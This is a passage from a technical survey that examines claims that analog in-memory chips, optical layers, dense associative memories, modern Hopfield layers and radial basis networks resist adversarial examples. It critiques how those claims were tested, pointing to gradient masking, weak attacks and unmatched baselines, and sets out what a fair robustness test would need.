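*DNNShield* (2022) found this pattern in tests on two larger networks, VGG16 and ResNet50. Most approximation methods worked fairly well against adversarial examples that the exact network misclassified with low or medium confidence, but methods with a fixed error rate were not enough against those it misclassified with high confidence.

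*Defending with Errors* (2022) claims that the advantage of approximate multipliers extends to white-box attacks. Whether it does depends on how the attack gets its gradient, because a slight change in the inputs can make the error of such a multiplier jump. Siddique and Hoque (2021), in *Is Approximation Universally Defensive Against Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks?*, questioned whether the protection is general, since later layers may mask some errors and pass on others. According to *Robust DCNN*, which proposes a new approximate design, existing designs typically can't resist every type of attack without losing accuracy on clean inputs.

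### A test on a physical chip

In *The Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Analog In-Memory Computing*, Lammie, Büchel and colleagues (2024) ran the first adversarial robustness experiments on real analog hardware. Earlier evidence had come from simulations. In *Rethinking Non-idealities in Memristive Crossbars for Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, for example, Bhattacharjee and Panda (2020) simulated crossbar errors and found that they made networks more robust without any further optimization.

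The chip, built by IBM, stores about 4.2 million weights in phase-change memory, whose conductance the chip can set. Lammie and colleagues used it to run a nine-layer residual network for CIFAR-10. They had first retrained the network with random noise of about 8% on its weights. This common method, called hardware-aware training, helps a network tolerate the chip's errors. They compared five versions of the network.

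| Version | Clean accuracy (%) | Where the attack was computed |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision, original | 88.4 | Same version |
| Full precision, retrained with noise | 87.8 | Same version |
| Simulated digital chip with 4-bit weights | 86.6 | Same version |
| Simulated analog chip | 84.9 | Same version |
| Real analog chip | 84.3 | Simulated analog chip |

The tests used PGD and two attacks that don't need a gradient, Square Attack and OnePixel, which changes only one or a few pixels. All three succeeded least often on the real chip. Among the physical designs compared with it, the simulated digital chip was the next hardest to fool. The retrained full-precision network was easier to fool than the simulated chip, and the original network was the easiest.

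The size of the chip's advantage is hard to state. Lammie and colleagues plotted the attack success rate as they raised the number of steps and the perturbation budget together, but did not report robust accuracy at a standard budget. The success rate also covers only the images that each version classified correctly before the attack. Noise tends to remove images near a class boundary from this group, and these are the easiest to attack. The effect is probably small, though. If an attack fooled 60 of 88 correctly classified images, and the chip misclassified 4 of those 60 even before the attack, excluding those 4 would lower the success rate only from 68% to 67%.

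Lammie and colleagues correctly point out that gradient masking can't affect Square Attack or OnePixel, but random noise can still mislead both. These attacks compare the scores of slightly different images, and if each score comes from a single noisy run, the search may keep a change that looked useful only by chance.

### Fixed errors and fresh noise

Lammie and colleagues simulated one kind of noise at a time to find out which mattered. They placed the noise either on the weights or on the output of each column, and sampled it either once or repeatedly during operation. They adjusted each kind until it lowered the network's clean accuracy by 5 points.

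Output noise protected the network better than weight noise. The proposed explanation is that the effect of weight noise depends on the input, while output noise is the same size for every input. The attack success rate was the same with fixed and fresh noise.

That second result is hard to reconcile with the idea that an analog chip resists attack because it is unpredictable. Fixed output noise adds a constant to each column's result, so a white-box attacker could compute the exact gradient of the altered network. The attack and the evaluation may have used different draws of the fixed errors, which would have made this a transfer test. Lammie and colleagues repeated each evaluation 10 times but don't say whether they redrew the fixed errors. Alternatively, the damage to the network may make it less sensitive to small changes.

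The noise that protected the network also lowered its accuracy. When the noise lowered accuracy by only 1 or 2.5 points, the simulated network was still more robust than without noise, but much less robust than the chip. Simulated ageing had a similar effect. As the conductances drifted, clean accuracy fell from 87.1% to 83.7% after a day and 80.9% after a week, while robustness tended to increase.

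Part of the benefit came from training, since the retrained full-precision network resisted attack better than the original even though neither had any noise when it ran. *Nonideality-aware training makes memristive networks more robust to adversarial attacks* (Joksas, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2024) studied the same effect in networks for memristors, another type of analog memory device. The 2025 journal version reports a significant improvement even when the developer had only limited knowledge of the errors the device would make. The gain may well be real, but a developer can train with noise and then run the network on an ordinary digital chip.

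### Putting the chip inside the attack

Lammie and colleagues also ran hardware-in-the-loop attacks, in which the attacker uses the physical chip to compute the adversarial examples. The chip can run a network but can't compute its gradient, so they reconstructed the gradient in software:

1. Send 2,000 random inputs through each crossbar and measure the outputs.
2. Find the weights that best explain these measurements, which captures the fixed errors of that chip.
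3. Run the image on the chip and record the input to every layer and the final class scores.
4. Compute the gradient in software from the estimated weights and the recorded values, with a straight-through estimator for any step functions.
5. Change the image, and repeat from the third step.

Lammie and colleagues tested 1,000 images with PGD and OnePixel. Both attacks fooled the chip more often than attacks computed on the simulated chip did. The same attacks fooled the simulated digital chip even more often. The researchers conclude that some robustness remains even when the attacker has full access.

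They don't mention averaging the attack's gradients over repeated runs. The 2,000 measurements, roughly eight for each weight in a column of 256, average out some of the noise in the estimated weights. But the recorded layer inputs and class scores seem to come from a single noisy run at each step. The study's 10 repetitions are evaluations of finished adversarial examples, so they don't make the attack stronger.

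The apparent advantage of parametric noise injection disappeared once Popovic and colleagues averaged over its noise. The same could happen with the analog chip, but nobody seems to have checked.

Lammie and colleagues argue that such attacks are slow, because each step depends on the one before and the chip can't work on several at once. But repeated runs of the same image don't depend on each other, so the chip could process them in quick succession. They also argue that an adversarial example made on one chip is specific to that chip and useless for attacking many at once. Their results cast some doubt on this, since examples computed on the simulated chip worked about as well on the real one, which had different random errors.

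### Larger networks

The chip is too small for a modern language model, so Lammie and colleagues ran RoBERTa, which has about 125 million parameters, on a simulated analog chip. They trained the model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The attack replaced words or parts of words while trying to keep the meaning similar. It succeeded less often on the simulated analog chip than on the digital versions over a range of settings. Clean accuracy was 82.0% on the simulated analog chip and 86.2% at full precision.

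The text attack replaces words, which can change the correct answer, a problem that image attacks mostly avoid. In one example, it turned a question about visiting museums and art galleries into a jumble that mentions neither. A lower attack success rate on such examples is weak evidence of robustness, since the right answer is unclear.

They also simulated a larger image network on photographs of 10,000 plant and animal species. The analog version again resisted all three attacks best. Its clean accuracy was 57.7%, compared with 60.1% at full precision.

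### A random layer made of light

Optical hardware can also hide a network's weights from an attacker. Cappelli, Ohana and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness by Design through Analog Computing and Synthetic Gradients*, added an optical layer to a VGG-16 network, after its convolutional layers. The network first reduces its features x to single bits. The device then shines light carrying these bits through a material that scatters it, and a camera measures the brightness of the result:

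$$m = |Ux|^2.$$

The matrix U describes the scattering. It is random but fixed, and not even the developer knows its entries. Ordinary training can't send a gradient back through an unknown matrix, so Cappelli and colleagues trained the layers below it with a synthetic gradient, which is a random projection of the network's output error.

Two PGD attacks were run on the real device. One used the synthetic gradient, and the other used a version of BPDA that replaced the sign function with a smooth curve and the unknown matrix with a different random matrix. The network with the optical layer kept 20 to 40 percentage points more accuracy than an ordinary VGG-16, and their clean accuracy was about the same.

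Both attacks used a poor gradient. Cappelli and colleagues partly acknowledge this, saying that the synthetic gradient is good enough for training but not well suited to making adversarial examples. A different random matrix is no better, because it contains no information about the real one. The attacks therefore test the protection that comes from keeping the network's parameters secret, and don't show how the network behaves when the attacker has them.

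An attacker with direct access to the device can estimate the matrix. For a matrix with 10,000 columns and 100,000 rows, the fastest known method takes 72 minutes to reach an error of 32%, and 19 hours to reach 8%. An attacker doesn't need an exact matrix, though Cappelli and colleagues regard such errors as an obstacle. If the errors are random, a gradient computed from the estimate with 32% error should still point in nearly the right direction, with a cosine similarity of roughly 0.9 to the true gradient. An attack with the estimated matrix would be a much better test. The defender could regularly change the matrix and retrain the final classifier, so that earlier estimates no longer apply.

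The optical network also did better against attacks that don't need the matrix. With up to 15,000 queries per image, the strongest black-box attack fooled the ordinary network on every CIFAR-10 image and the optical one on 70%. Cappelli and colleagues simulated the optical layer for this test and traced the benefit to the combination of random projection and rounding to single bits. As with 8-bit networks, the rounding may simply have made the attack's search harder.

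In transfer tests on CIFAR-10, the optical network's accuracy was 15 to 45 points higher than the ordinary network's, and most of that gain was attributed to the training method. The attacker's substitute was an ordinary VGG-16, which resembles the ordinary target much more closely than it does a network trained with synthetic gradients. A later design from this line of work, *ROPUST* (2021), adds an optical layer to networks that are already robust, so it doesn't test whether the optics alone would protect an ordinary network.

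Doing arithmetic with light gives no protection by itself. *Adversarial attacks on an optical neural network* (Jiao, Song and Xiang, 2022) attacked a network that multiplies a vector by a matrix using a mesh of interferometers, which split and recombine beams of light. The network had a single linear layer and was 91.3% accurate on MNIST and 83.5% on Fashion-MNIST. Out of 200 images that it had classified correctly, the attack made it misclassify 84% for MNIST and 88% for Fashion-MNIST.

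The attack balanced the change in two class scores against a penalty γ on the size of the perturbation, with no fixed budget. For a linear network, the best perturbation is a fixed pattern proportional to the difference between the two classes' weights, divided by 2γ. Lowering γ makes the perturbation larger, so the images the attack failed on aren't evidence of any special resistance. The paper describes no noise in the device, and without noise the mesh computes the same function as a digital linear classifier.

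### Corrupted weights are a different threat

*The Unlikely Hero* (Lu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) describes the imperfections of analog photonic networks, in its title, as a built-in defender against adversarial attacks. In these attacks, the attacker flips up to 100 bits in the memory that stores the network's weights, rather than altering the input.

Flipping the top bit of a 4-bit weight can turn −3 into 5. Lu and colleagues protect the most sensitive weights by storing them in a unary code, where the number of ones gives the value. A 4 becomes 11110000, and flipping any one bit changes it by only 1. Some optical hardware already uses this code. A second method detects groups of corrupted weights and replaces them with safer values. Together, the two methods kept accuracy close to normal with less than 3% extra memory. This helps protect against tampering, but the experiments don't test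 whether the network resists adversarial examples.

*Model‐Inversion‐Resistant Physical Unclonable Neural Network Using Vertical NAND Flash Memory* addresses another separate threat, model inversion, in which an attacker tries to reconstruct images that resemble the training data. The device has a layer whose random values are unique to each chip, and reconstructions became mostly meaningless when the attacker had the layer from a different chip. As with the optical matrix, the protection depends on the attacker not having the right values.

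### What a fair test would need

A fair test of an analog chip would compute the attack on the chip itself, as Lammie and colleagues did, and average each gradient over enough repeated runs. The attack should also keep going after the first wrong answer, because an image that barely crosses the decision boundary on one run may be classified correctly on the next.

More noise doesn't always mean more protection. *Decoupling the Dual Impact of NISQ Noise on Quantum Adversarial Robustness* tested noisy quantum circuits with several attacks, including PGD with averaged gradients. On the most vulnerable dataset, the attack success rate varied by up to a factor of two with the noise level, and FGSM and ordinary PGD worked best at low or moderate noise.

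The digital baseline should have the same training and the same noise, added in software. Simulations by Lammie and colleagues suggest that the analog chip would have no advantage over this baseline. A simulated network with only output noise was more robust than the real chip, but the comparison is inexact because the simulated network lost 5 points of clean accuracy and the chip lost 4.1. The result still suggests that any benefit comes from the noise rather than the analog device.

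The comparison should also hold clean accuracy equal, because a developer willing to lose four points of it could use some adversarial training instead. It would then show whether an analog chip's noise is worth keeping. Engineers are currently trying to remove that noise. *Achieving high precision in analog in-memory computing systems* (Mannocci, Larelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods such as error-correcting codes and repeated digital refinement, and *Roadmap on Neuromorphic Photonics* (Brunner, Shastri and colleagues, 2025) lists resistance to noise among the challenges common to all photonic platforms. Lammie and colleagues expect the inherent robustness of analog chips to decline as the devices improve, unless designers deliberately put some of the noise back.

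## Do dense associative memories resist adversarial inputs?

An associative memory turns a damaged input back into the stored pattern that the input most resembles. It might therefore undo an adversarial perturbation too, if the perturbation acts like other kinds of damage.

### Memories as low points of an energy

A Hopfield network, which the physicist John Hopfield described in 1982, has N units that are each +1 or −1. It stores patterns of the same form. If sᵢ is the current value of unit i and ξᵢ is its value in stored pattern μ, the overlap between the two is

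$$m_\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \xi_i^\mu s_i.$$

The overlap is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if half the units agree. Dehghani (2026), in *Memory as an Energy Landscape*, writes the network's energy as

$$E = -\frac{N}{2}\sum_\mu m_\mu^2.$$

The network checks one unit at a time and flips it if that lowers the energy. Since the energy never rises, the process must end in a state where no single flip would lower it further. In a simulation by Dehghani, a network of 400 units stored 18 random patterns and recovered one of them perfectly when 28% of its units started with the wrong value.

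Recall can also end in a state that isn't a stored memory. One such state is a majority vote among three stored random patterns. It has an overlap of about 1/2 with each, so its energy is −3N/8, not far above the −N/2 of a real memory. Recall of random patterns breaks down once the network stores more than about 0.138N of them.

A dense associative memory replaces the square with a steeper function F:

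$$E = -\sum_\mu F\Big(\sum_i \xi_i^\mu s_i\Big), \qquad F(x) = x^n.$$

With n = 2 this is the original network, apart from a scale factor. Higher powers give more weight to the best match. If an input has an overlap of 0.9 with one memory and 0.8 with another, the first memory counts 1.3 times as much as the second at n = 2, but about 34 times as much at n = 30. Many weaker matches can still outweigh the best one, but at n = 30 this takes 35 memories at 0.8 or about 45 million at 0.5. The number of random patterns the network can store also grows with n, roughly as N to the power n − 1.

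### The same network as a classifier

The best-known robustness claim comes from Krotov and Hopfield (2017), in *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs*. They trained networks with n = 2, 3, 20 and 30 on MNIST. Each had 784 units for the pixels, ten for the classes and 2,000 memories. The class units all start at −1, meaning "off", and the network compares the energy with each one on and off:

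$$Y_\alpha = \tanh\Big[\beta\sum_\mu \big(F(b_{\mu\alpha}+c_{\mu\alpha}) - F(b_{\mu\alpha}-c_{\mu\alpha})\big)\Big].$$

Here b is the match between memory μ and the image, adjusted for the other nine class units, and c is the memory's value for class α. F is zero for negative inputs. If c is small compared with b, the difference is close to 2cF′(b), so

$$Y_\alpha \approx \tanh\Big[2\beta\sum_\mu c_{\mu\alpha}\,F'(b_{\mu\alpha})\Big].$$

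This is an ordinary classifier with one hidden layer of 2,000 units and the activation function F′. At n = 2, F′ is a ReLU multiplied by 2, so the n = 2 network can serve as a conventional baseline.

The classifier updates each class unit once and never changes the pixels, so unlike a Hopfield network, it doesn't repair a damaged image. Any protection has to come from how it compares the image with its memories.

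Krotov and Hopfield trained the memories by gradient descent instead of storing copies of training images. At low powers, each memory is a feature that helps recognize several digits. At high powers, most memories look like a version of one digit, which Krotov and Hopfield call a prototype. Clean error rates were 1.51% at a power of n = 2, 1.44% at n = 3, 1.61% at n = 20 and 1.80% at n = 30. The networks are unusually well matched in size, training and clean accuracy.

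### Three experiments on MNIST

Krotov and Hopfield first started from random noise and changed it until the network saw a chosen digit in it. Each step was

$$v \leftarrow v - \varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla_v C}{\|\nabla_v C\|_2},$$

where v is the image and C measures how far the outputs are from the chosen answer. With n = 2 or 3, the result was meaningless speckle. With n = 20 or 30, it was a recognizable digit. This search uses the network's own gradient, but it looks for nonsense images that the network accepts, not for small changes to real ones.

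Krotov and Hopfield also tested each network on 1,000 images made this way on each of the others. The n = 3 network was very confident about the speckle images made on the n = 2 network, while the n = 20 and n = 30 networks were about 10% confident, which is chance level for ten digits. High powers probably cause this low confidence directly, because an input that resembles no prototype has small overlaps, and raising them to the 30th power makes them nearly zero. Krotov and Hopfield suggest using a high-power network as a detector to screen inputs for a more accurate network.

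In the second experiment, they changed an image of a real digit along the gradient towards the network's second choice until its top two classes tied. At low powers, the resulting image looked like the original with a little speckle. At n = 30, it looked like a blend of two digits, or like the original with a faint "ghost" of the other digit.

The ghosts appear because, by the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the image is a weighted sum of the stored memories, so every step adds some memories to the image and subtracts others. *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (2026) similarly describes gradient attacks as finding features in a network's weights and adding them to the data. The perturbation therefore looks like the memories, whether they resemble speckle or digits. Its appearance shows what the network has stored, but not how much the image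 must change before the network misclassifies it.

An image with a faint second digit can also be an adversarial example, because the usual MNIST perturbation budget of 0.3 is enough to add that digit while the first remains easy to read. Krotov and Hopfield show sample images but don't report the size of the changes.

The third experiment tested whether adversarial images transfer between networks. The researchers altered each of the 10,000 test images separately for each network, stopping one step past the point where that network scored two classes equally. Every network, including the n = 30 network, misclassified about 99% of the images made on it. But the n = 30 network correctly classified 97% of the images made on the n = 2 and n = 3 networks, about one percentage point below its accuracy on clean images. Images made on the n = 30 network did fool the low-power networks.

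Another network can easily classify an image correctly when it is barely past a tie, so the 97% was measured against a weak attack. However, images made on one low-power network did fool the other, so the attack's weakness alone doesn't explain the difference. A likely reason is that fooling the n = 30 network takes larger changes to the image, at least along the paths the attack took. That would be real robustness, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

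### Is the claim empirically supported?

The claim has some empirical support, because the transfer result covers the whole MNIST test set and the baselines are well matched. But none of the three experiments measures robust accuracy. The white-box search had no perturbation budget, so it was bound to succeed eventually on every network.

Krotov and Hopfield's claim that high-power networks fail only on ambiguous images rests on a handful of pictures and their own impression of them. They didn't ask other people to label the images, whereas Qin and colleagues did in their work on capsule networks. Krotov and Hopfield also followed only one path from each image, and another path might lead to a wrong answer without a second digit appearing in the image.

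High powers could mask the gradient. Raising an overlap by 10% multiplies its 30th power by about 17, so the sum inside the tanh can grow large enough that the output rounds to exactly 1 or −1, where the gradient is zero. This doesn't seem to have affected the original experiments, because Krotov and Hopfield scaled every gradient to length 1 and their search carried almost every image past the tie. But it could mislead someone who ran standard attack software on the same network. Computing the loss from the sum inside the tanh would avoid most of the problem.

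Relying on MNIST is a more serious limitation. Handwritten versions of the same digit largely cover the same pixels, so a few hundred prototypes per class can represent them well, but two photographs of dogs may have hardly any pixels in common. Krotov and Hopfield used only fully connected networks and left convolutional ones to future work.

They also tried ordinary deep networks with steeper activation functions. These resisted attack better than ReLU networks but worse than the dense memories, so the power alone doesn't explain the result. Dehghani likewise warns against extending the claim to any network with high-degree activations.

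### A theory of prototypes

*Dense Hopfield networks in the teacher-student setting* (Thériault and Tantari, 2024) offers an explanation for why prototypes should help. A "teacher" network contains a single hidden pattern and produces noisy examples of it. A "student" network stores the examples and is used to recover the pattern. If the examples closely resemble the pattern, the student can settle on one of them, but if they are very noisy, it has to combine weak evidence from many examples, much as a low-power network combines features.

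An attacker can push the student towards one stored example. This can cause an error when the example is a poor copy of the pattern, but it achieves nothing when every example is nearly the right answer. *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* concludes that the latter regime is robust by definition.

That conclusion depends on having only one pattern to recover. A digit classifier stores prototypes of ten classes, so an attacker who pushes a 3 towards a stored 8 reaches a valid memory with the wrong label. The theory explains why attacks on high-power networks produce meaningful images, but not how large the changes must be. It also assumes random patterns and an infinitely large network.

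The data matter as well as the power. McAlister, Robins and Szymanski (2024) found in *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning* that even an ordinary Hopfield network forms prototypes when it stores many similar examples, and that these prototypes attract nearby states more strongly when the examples are more alike. This is another reason to expect better results on MNIST than on photographs.

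### Corrupting a memory during recall

Gaikwad (2026), in *Algorithmic Analysis of Dense Associative Memory*, studied an attacker who interferes while the network is retrieving a pattern. The network stores p random patterns and starts at an overlap γ with the target. In each of ten rounds, the attacker flips a share ρ of all units, choosing only units that are currently correct, and the network then updates every unit once. With α = p/Nⁿ⁻¹ as the storage load, Gaikwad predicts that retrieval survives up to

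$$\rho^* = \tfrac12\big(\gamma - n(n-1)\alpha\big).$$

For γ = 0.6, n = 3 and α = 0.005, this is ½(0.6 − 0.03) = 0.285, so the attacker would need to flip 28.5% of the units per round. The measured threshold, at which retrieval succeeded half the time, was much lower. The table also shows the limit from the paper's main theorem, ½(1/n − 2(n−1)α), and a cautious estimate based on the largest overlap between any two stored patterns.

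| Units | Patterns | Load α | Predicted | Main theorem | Cautious estimate | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,250 | 0.005 | 0.285 | 0.157 | 0.076 | 0.16 |
| 500 | 2,500 | 0.01 | 0.270 | 0.147 | 0.072 | 0.14 |
| 500 | 5,000 | 0.02 | 0.240 | 0.127 | 0.064 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 0.005 | 0.285 | 0.157 | 0.132 | 0.18 |

Only the cautious estimate is below the measured threshold in every row. The main theorem's limit is above it in two rows, which should not happen with a guarantee. This seems to be because the proof derives a limit for retrieval starting at an overlap of γ that is smaller by a factor of 1 − γ, or 0.063 in the first row, but the theorem states the larger number.

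The measured thresholds may be too high. Gaikwad tried a strong attacker, which flipped the units with the least support from the rest of the network, and a weaker one, which chose units partly at random. Both had the same threshold in every test. Gaikwad concludes that the attacker's strategy hardly matters here, but neither attacker aimed for a particular wrong memory.

Two random patterns differ in about half their units. An attacker could flip only correct units on which the target differs from one other stored pattern. Flipping 15% of all units this way lowers the overlap with the target from 0.6 to 0.3 and raises the overlap with the other pattern from 0 to 0.3. The state is then equally close to both patterns, so retrieval should fail at least half the time. The measured thresholds at the lightest load were 16% and 18%, so this attacker would probably do better than either of Gaikwad's.

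The attacker here repeatedly reverses whole units in the running network, whereas an ordinary adversarial example changes the input once, usually by a small amount at every pixel. The budget is the number of changed units, which Serban and colleagues list as the L0 norm. For an MNIST image, 16% would be about 125 pixels switched between black and white. Success means recovering a stored pattern, so the test doesn't measure how well the network classifies new images.

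Results for random patterns also don't carry over to real images. Gaikwad stored black-and-white versions of CIFAR-10 pictures and flipped 10% of the pixels at random. Retrieval always succeeded with 10 stored pictures, but only 53% of the time with 100 and almost never with 500. On MNIST it succeeded every time, even with 1,000 digits and 45% of the pixels flipped. But the conversion to black and white made the digits almost identical, with an average overlap of 0.998. Since a 95% match counted as success, retrieving the wrong digit would usually have counted too.

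### Modern Hopfield layers and attention

Modern Hopfield networks use continuous values and an exponential in place of a power. Santos, Niculae and colleagues (2024), in *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks*, give the energy of a state q with stored patterns x₁ to x_N as

$$E(q) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log\sum_{i=1}^N \exp(\beta\,x_i^\top q) + \frac12\|q\|^2,$$

apart from a constant. Each update replaces q with a weighted average of the stored patterns:

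$$q \leftarrow \sum_i p_i\,x_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\exp(\beta\,x_i^\top q)}{\sum_k \exp(\beta\,x_k^\top q)}.$$

The number β has much the same effect as the power n. If two patterns score 0.9 and 0.8, their weights are 52% and 48% at β = 1, and 95% and 5% at β = 30. Santos and colleagues note that the update only approximates a stored pattern and may settle on a mixture of several.

The same formula describes attention, which lets each part of a transformer's input draw information from the other parts. Attention compares a query with a set of keys and returns a weighted average of the corresponding values. If the keys and values are both the stored patterns, and β is one over the square root of their length, one step of attention equals one Hopfield update. Dehghani points out that real transformers usually compute queries, keys and values differently, and pass the result through a fixed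 stack of different layers instead of repeating one update until the output stops changing.

This identity is no reason to expect robustness, because it also applies to networks that attackers already fool. Lammie and colleagues, for example, used word-replacement attacks to fool RoBERTa, which is built from attention layers. In self-attention, the keys and values also come from the input, so an attacker can change the memories along with the query.

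The update itself can enlarge a perturbation as well as shrink it. With two stored patterns a distance d apart, a small change to q along the line between them is multiplied by

$$\beta\,p_1\,p_2\,d^2.$$

For β = 30 and d = 1, the factor is 7.5 when the two patterns have equal scores and about 0.004 when one scores 0.3 more than the other. An attacker can search for the input changes that the network amplifies, as with rounding to a few bits.

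Direct attacks on these memories are rare. In *Robust Auto-associative Memory via Convolutional Restricted Hopfield Networks*, Lin, Yeap and Kiringa (2026) attacked modern Hopfield networks and their own new design on STL, a set of colour photographs. The new design's error in reconstructing the original images was often about a tenth of that of the modern Hopfield networks. They attribute the smaller error to the new design's stored patterns acting as stable end points.

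The comparison may be unequal because the new design applies a sign function to the encoded image before it reaches the memory. An attacker needs a substitute gradient for that step, but not for a modern Hopfield network, which is smooth throughout. A low reconstruction error also doesn't show that a classifier would give the right answer.

Nobody seems to have published the robust accuracy of either Krotov and Hopfield's networks or a classifier built on modern Hopfield layers under a well-tuned PGD attack with a fixed budget and a matched baseline. Such a test would take little compute for the MNIST networks. Researchers could attack the n = 2 and n = 30 versions at several budgets, computing the loss before the tanh, and also use the Boundary Attack to compare the smallest changes that fool each one.

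## Do radial basis units and distance-based outputs resist attack?

A radial basis unit measures how close an input is to a stored centre, much as a dense associative memory compares an input with its prototypes. If d is the distance from the centre, with each coordinate scaled by a learned factor, the unit outputs

$$\exp(-d^2).$$

A Gaussian radial basis unit with output exp(−d²) gives 1 at its centre, 0.37 at a distance of d = 1 and about 0.0001 at d = 3. A linear unit's output keeps growing as the input moves along its weights, so a network of linear units can be very confident about inputs very unlike its training data. Goodfellow and colleagues blamed adversarial examples on near-linearity and therefore saw radial basis units as a promising alternative.

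### A mistake made with low confidence

A shallow radial basis network and two classifiers of more conventional design were attacked with FGSM on MNIST, at a budget of 0.25. The table gives percentages.

| Classifier | Error rate under attack | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression (linear) | 99.9 | 79.3 |
| Maxout network (piecewise linear) | 89.4 | 97.6 |
| Shallow radial basis network | 55.4 | 1.2 |

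Goodfellow and colleagues called radial basis networks "naturally immune" to adversarial examples because their confidence is low when they are fooled. But the network classified only 44.6% of the attacked images correctly, and its average confidence on clean images was 60.6%.

Low confidence helps only if the network rejects inputs below some confidence threshold, so the defence should be tested with attacks that try to exceed that threshold. FGSM raises the loss for the correct class, which pushes the image away from that class's centre but not necessarily towards another, so low confidence is expected. An attacker who wants a confident mistake would instead reduce the distance to a wrong centre.

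That can be genuinely difficult in a shallow network. If the network measures ordinary L2 distance between the image and its centres, a perturbation of size δ changes each distance by at most δ. The nearest centre therefore can't change as long as

$$\delta < \frac{d_{\text{wrong}} - d_{\text{right}}}{2}.$$

This guarantee doesn't depend on any attack, but shallow radial basis networks generalize poorly because a shifted or slanted digit may be far from the unit's centre. Goodfellow and colleagues tried deeper versions, and every one nonlinear enough to resist attack had a high error rate even on its training images.

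### Slopes that vanish away from the centre

Radial basis units can easily mask gradients. The slope of exp(−d²) has size 2d exp(−d²), which shrinks rapidly at large d, while the slope of d² grows.

| Distance d | Slope of exp(−d²) | Slope of d² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 × 10⁻⁴ | 6 |
| 5 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10 |
| 11 | 6 × 10⁻⁵² | 22 |

FGSM and PGD use only the sign of the gradient, so a small slope doesn't always stop them. But backpropagation multiplies slopes from layer to layer, and rounding can erase a tiny term when the software adds it to a larger one. At a distance of 11, single-precision arithmetic rounds the slope to exactly zero.

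In the output layer, the attacker can take the logarithm and work with −d² directly. This doesn't change which class scores highest, and it makes the slope largest where it had vanished. In a hidden layer, the exponential has to stay because later layers depend on it, but the attacker can use BPDA with a gentler slope.

### Rejecting inputs that are far from every centre

Habib Zadeh, Hosseini and Sra (2018), in *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited*, tried to get both accuracy and rejection by measuring distances between features instead of pixels. A small convolutional network f turns the image into ten features, and each class k has its own distance:

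$$d_k(x) = \big\|A_k^\top f(x) + b_k\big\|_p^p.$$

The class with the smallest distance wins. The training loss for an image of class y is

$$d_y(x) + \sum_{j\neq y}\max\big(0,\;\lambda - d_j(x)\big),$$

which pulls the image towards its own class and pushes it at least λ away from the others. There is no exponential in this loss, so it avoids the vanishing slopes. After training, the network rejects any input whose smallest distance exceeds a threshold T.

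With rejection switched off, their best networks classified 99.2% of MNIST test images correctly, compared with 99.1% for a convolutional network with an ordinary output layer. They then lowered the threshold until accuracy fell to 98% or 95%. At the stricter setting, accuracy was about four percentage points lower because the network rejected images it would have classified correctly.

They ran standard attacks from a software library, with default settings, on the first 100 test images, targeting each of the nine wrong classes for every image. The table shows the average number of wrong classes reached per image, counting a rejected image as a failed attack.

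| Network | Clean accuracy (%) | FGSM | Iterated FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 99.1 | 1.80 | 1.03 |
| Deep radial basis | 98 | 0.79 | 3.93 |
| Deep radial basis | 95 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Convolutional, trained with noise | 99.1 | 2.18 | 1.16 |
| Deep radial basis, trained with noise | 98 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Deep radial basis, trained with noise | 95 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

The attacks were too weak to show that the radial basis networks trained with noise are as robust as they look. Even on the undefended convolutional network, iterated FGSM reached only about one wrong class in nine and did worse than single-step FGSM.

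Habib Zadeh and colleagues got a more informative result with L-BFGS, an optimizer that searches for a small perturbation without a fixed budget. Judging by their transfer figures, the attack succeeded for nearly all of the 900 combinations of image and wrong class on the radial basis networks trained without noise, even with rejection. The average L2 distance was about 2.0 at the 98% setting and 1.8 at the 95% setting, compared with 1.4 for the convolutional network.

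The first two numbers are in an odd order, because both settings belong to the same network and any image that passes the stricter threshold also passes the looser one. The looser setting therefore can't require a larger change, so the search evidently didn't find the smallest perturbations. Going by the lower number, fooling the radial basis network took a change about 30% larger, a modest advantage on an easy dataset.

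None of the attacks was designed to evade the rejection rule. The untargeted ones lowered the score of the correct class, and most of the resulting images were far from every centre, so the network rejected them. A better attack would choose a wrong class t and reduce d_t until it was both the smallest distance and below T.

Transfer attacks also did badly, but they often failed against a second convolutional network, trained with noise, as well. Among FGSM examples that fooled the first convolutional network, the radial basis network at the 98% setting misclassified 24% and rejected 34%, while the second convolutional network misclassified 39%. With L-BFGS examples, which barely cross the boundary, the radial basis network misclassified 0.6% and the second convolutional network 2%. Such examples hardly transfer to any network, so the low error rate is weak evidence that radial basis units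 resist attack.

### Using a maximum in place of a sum

de Alfaro (2018), in *Neural Networks with Structural Resistance to Adversarial Attacks*, put radial basis units in every layer and changed how they measure distance. His RBFI units ("I" for the infinity norm) use only the coordinate with the largest scaled difference:

$$\exp\Big(-\max_i\,\big(u_i(x_i-w_i)\big)^2\Big).$$

Here w is the centre and uᵢ is the scaling factor for input i. Many small changes can't add up, because only one input determines the unit's output at a time. Some units output 1 minus this value, so the network can combine units like AND and OR gates.

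Changing a single pixel by as much as 0.3 can still reduce a unit's output from 1 to 0.44 when the scaling factor is 3, the highest value de Alfaro normally allowed.

These networks reached only about 86% accuracy on MNIST when trained with ordinary gradients. The exponential is nearly flat far from the centre, and the maximum passes a gradient to just one input. De Alfaro therefore replaced both derivatives during training. For the exponential of −z, he used −1/√(1+z) instead of −exp(−z), and for the maximum, he passed some of the gradient to every input close to the largest. With these pseudo-derivatives, accuracy rose to 97%.

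The next table shows accuracy in percent for networks of the same size, without adversarial training, at a budget of 0.3.

| Units | Clean | FGSM | Iterated FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 98.6 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 67.4 |
| Sigmoid | 96.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 38.8 |
| RBFI | 97.0 | 94.9 | 93.3 | 93.3 |

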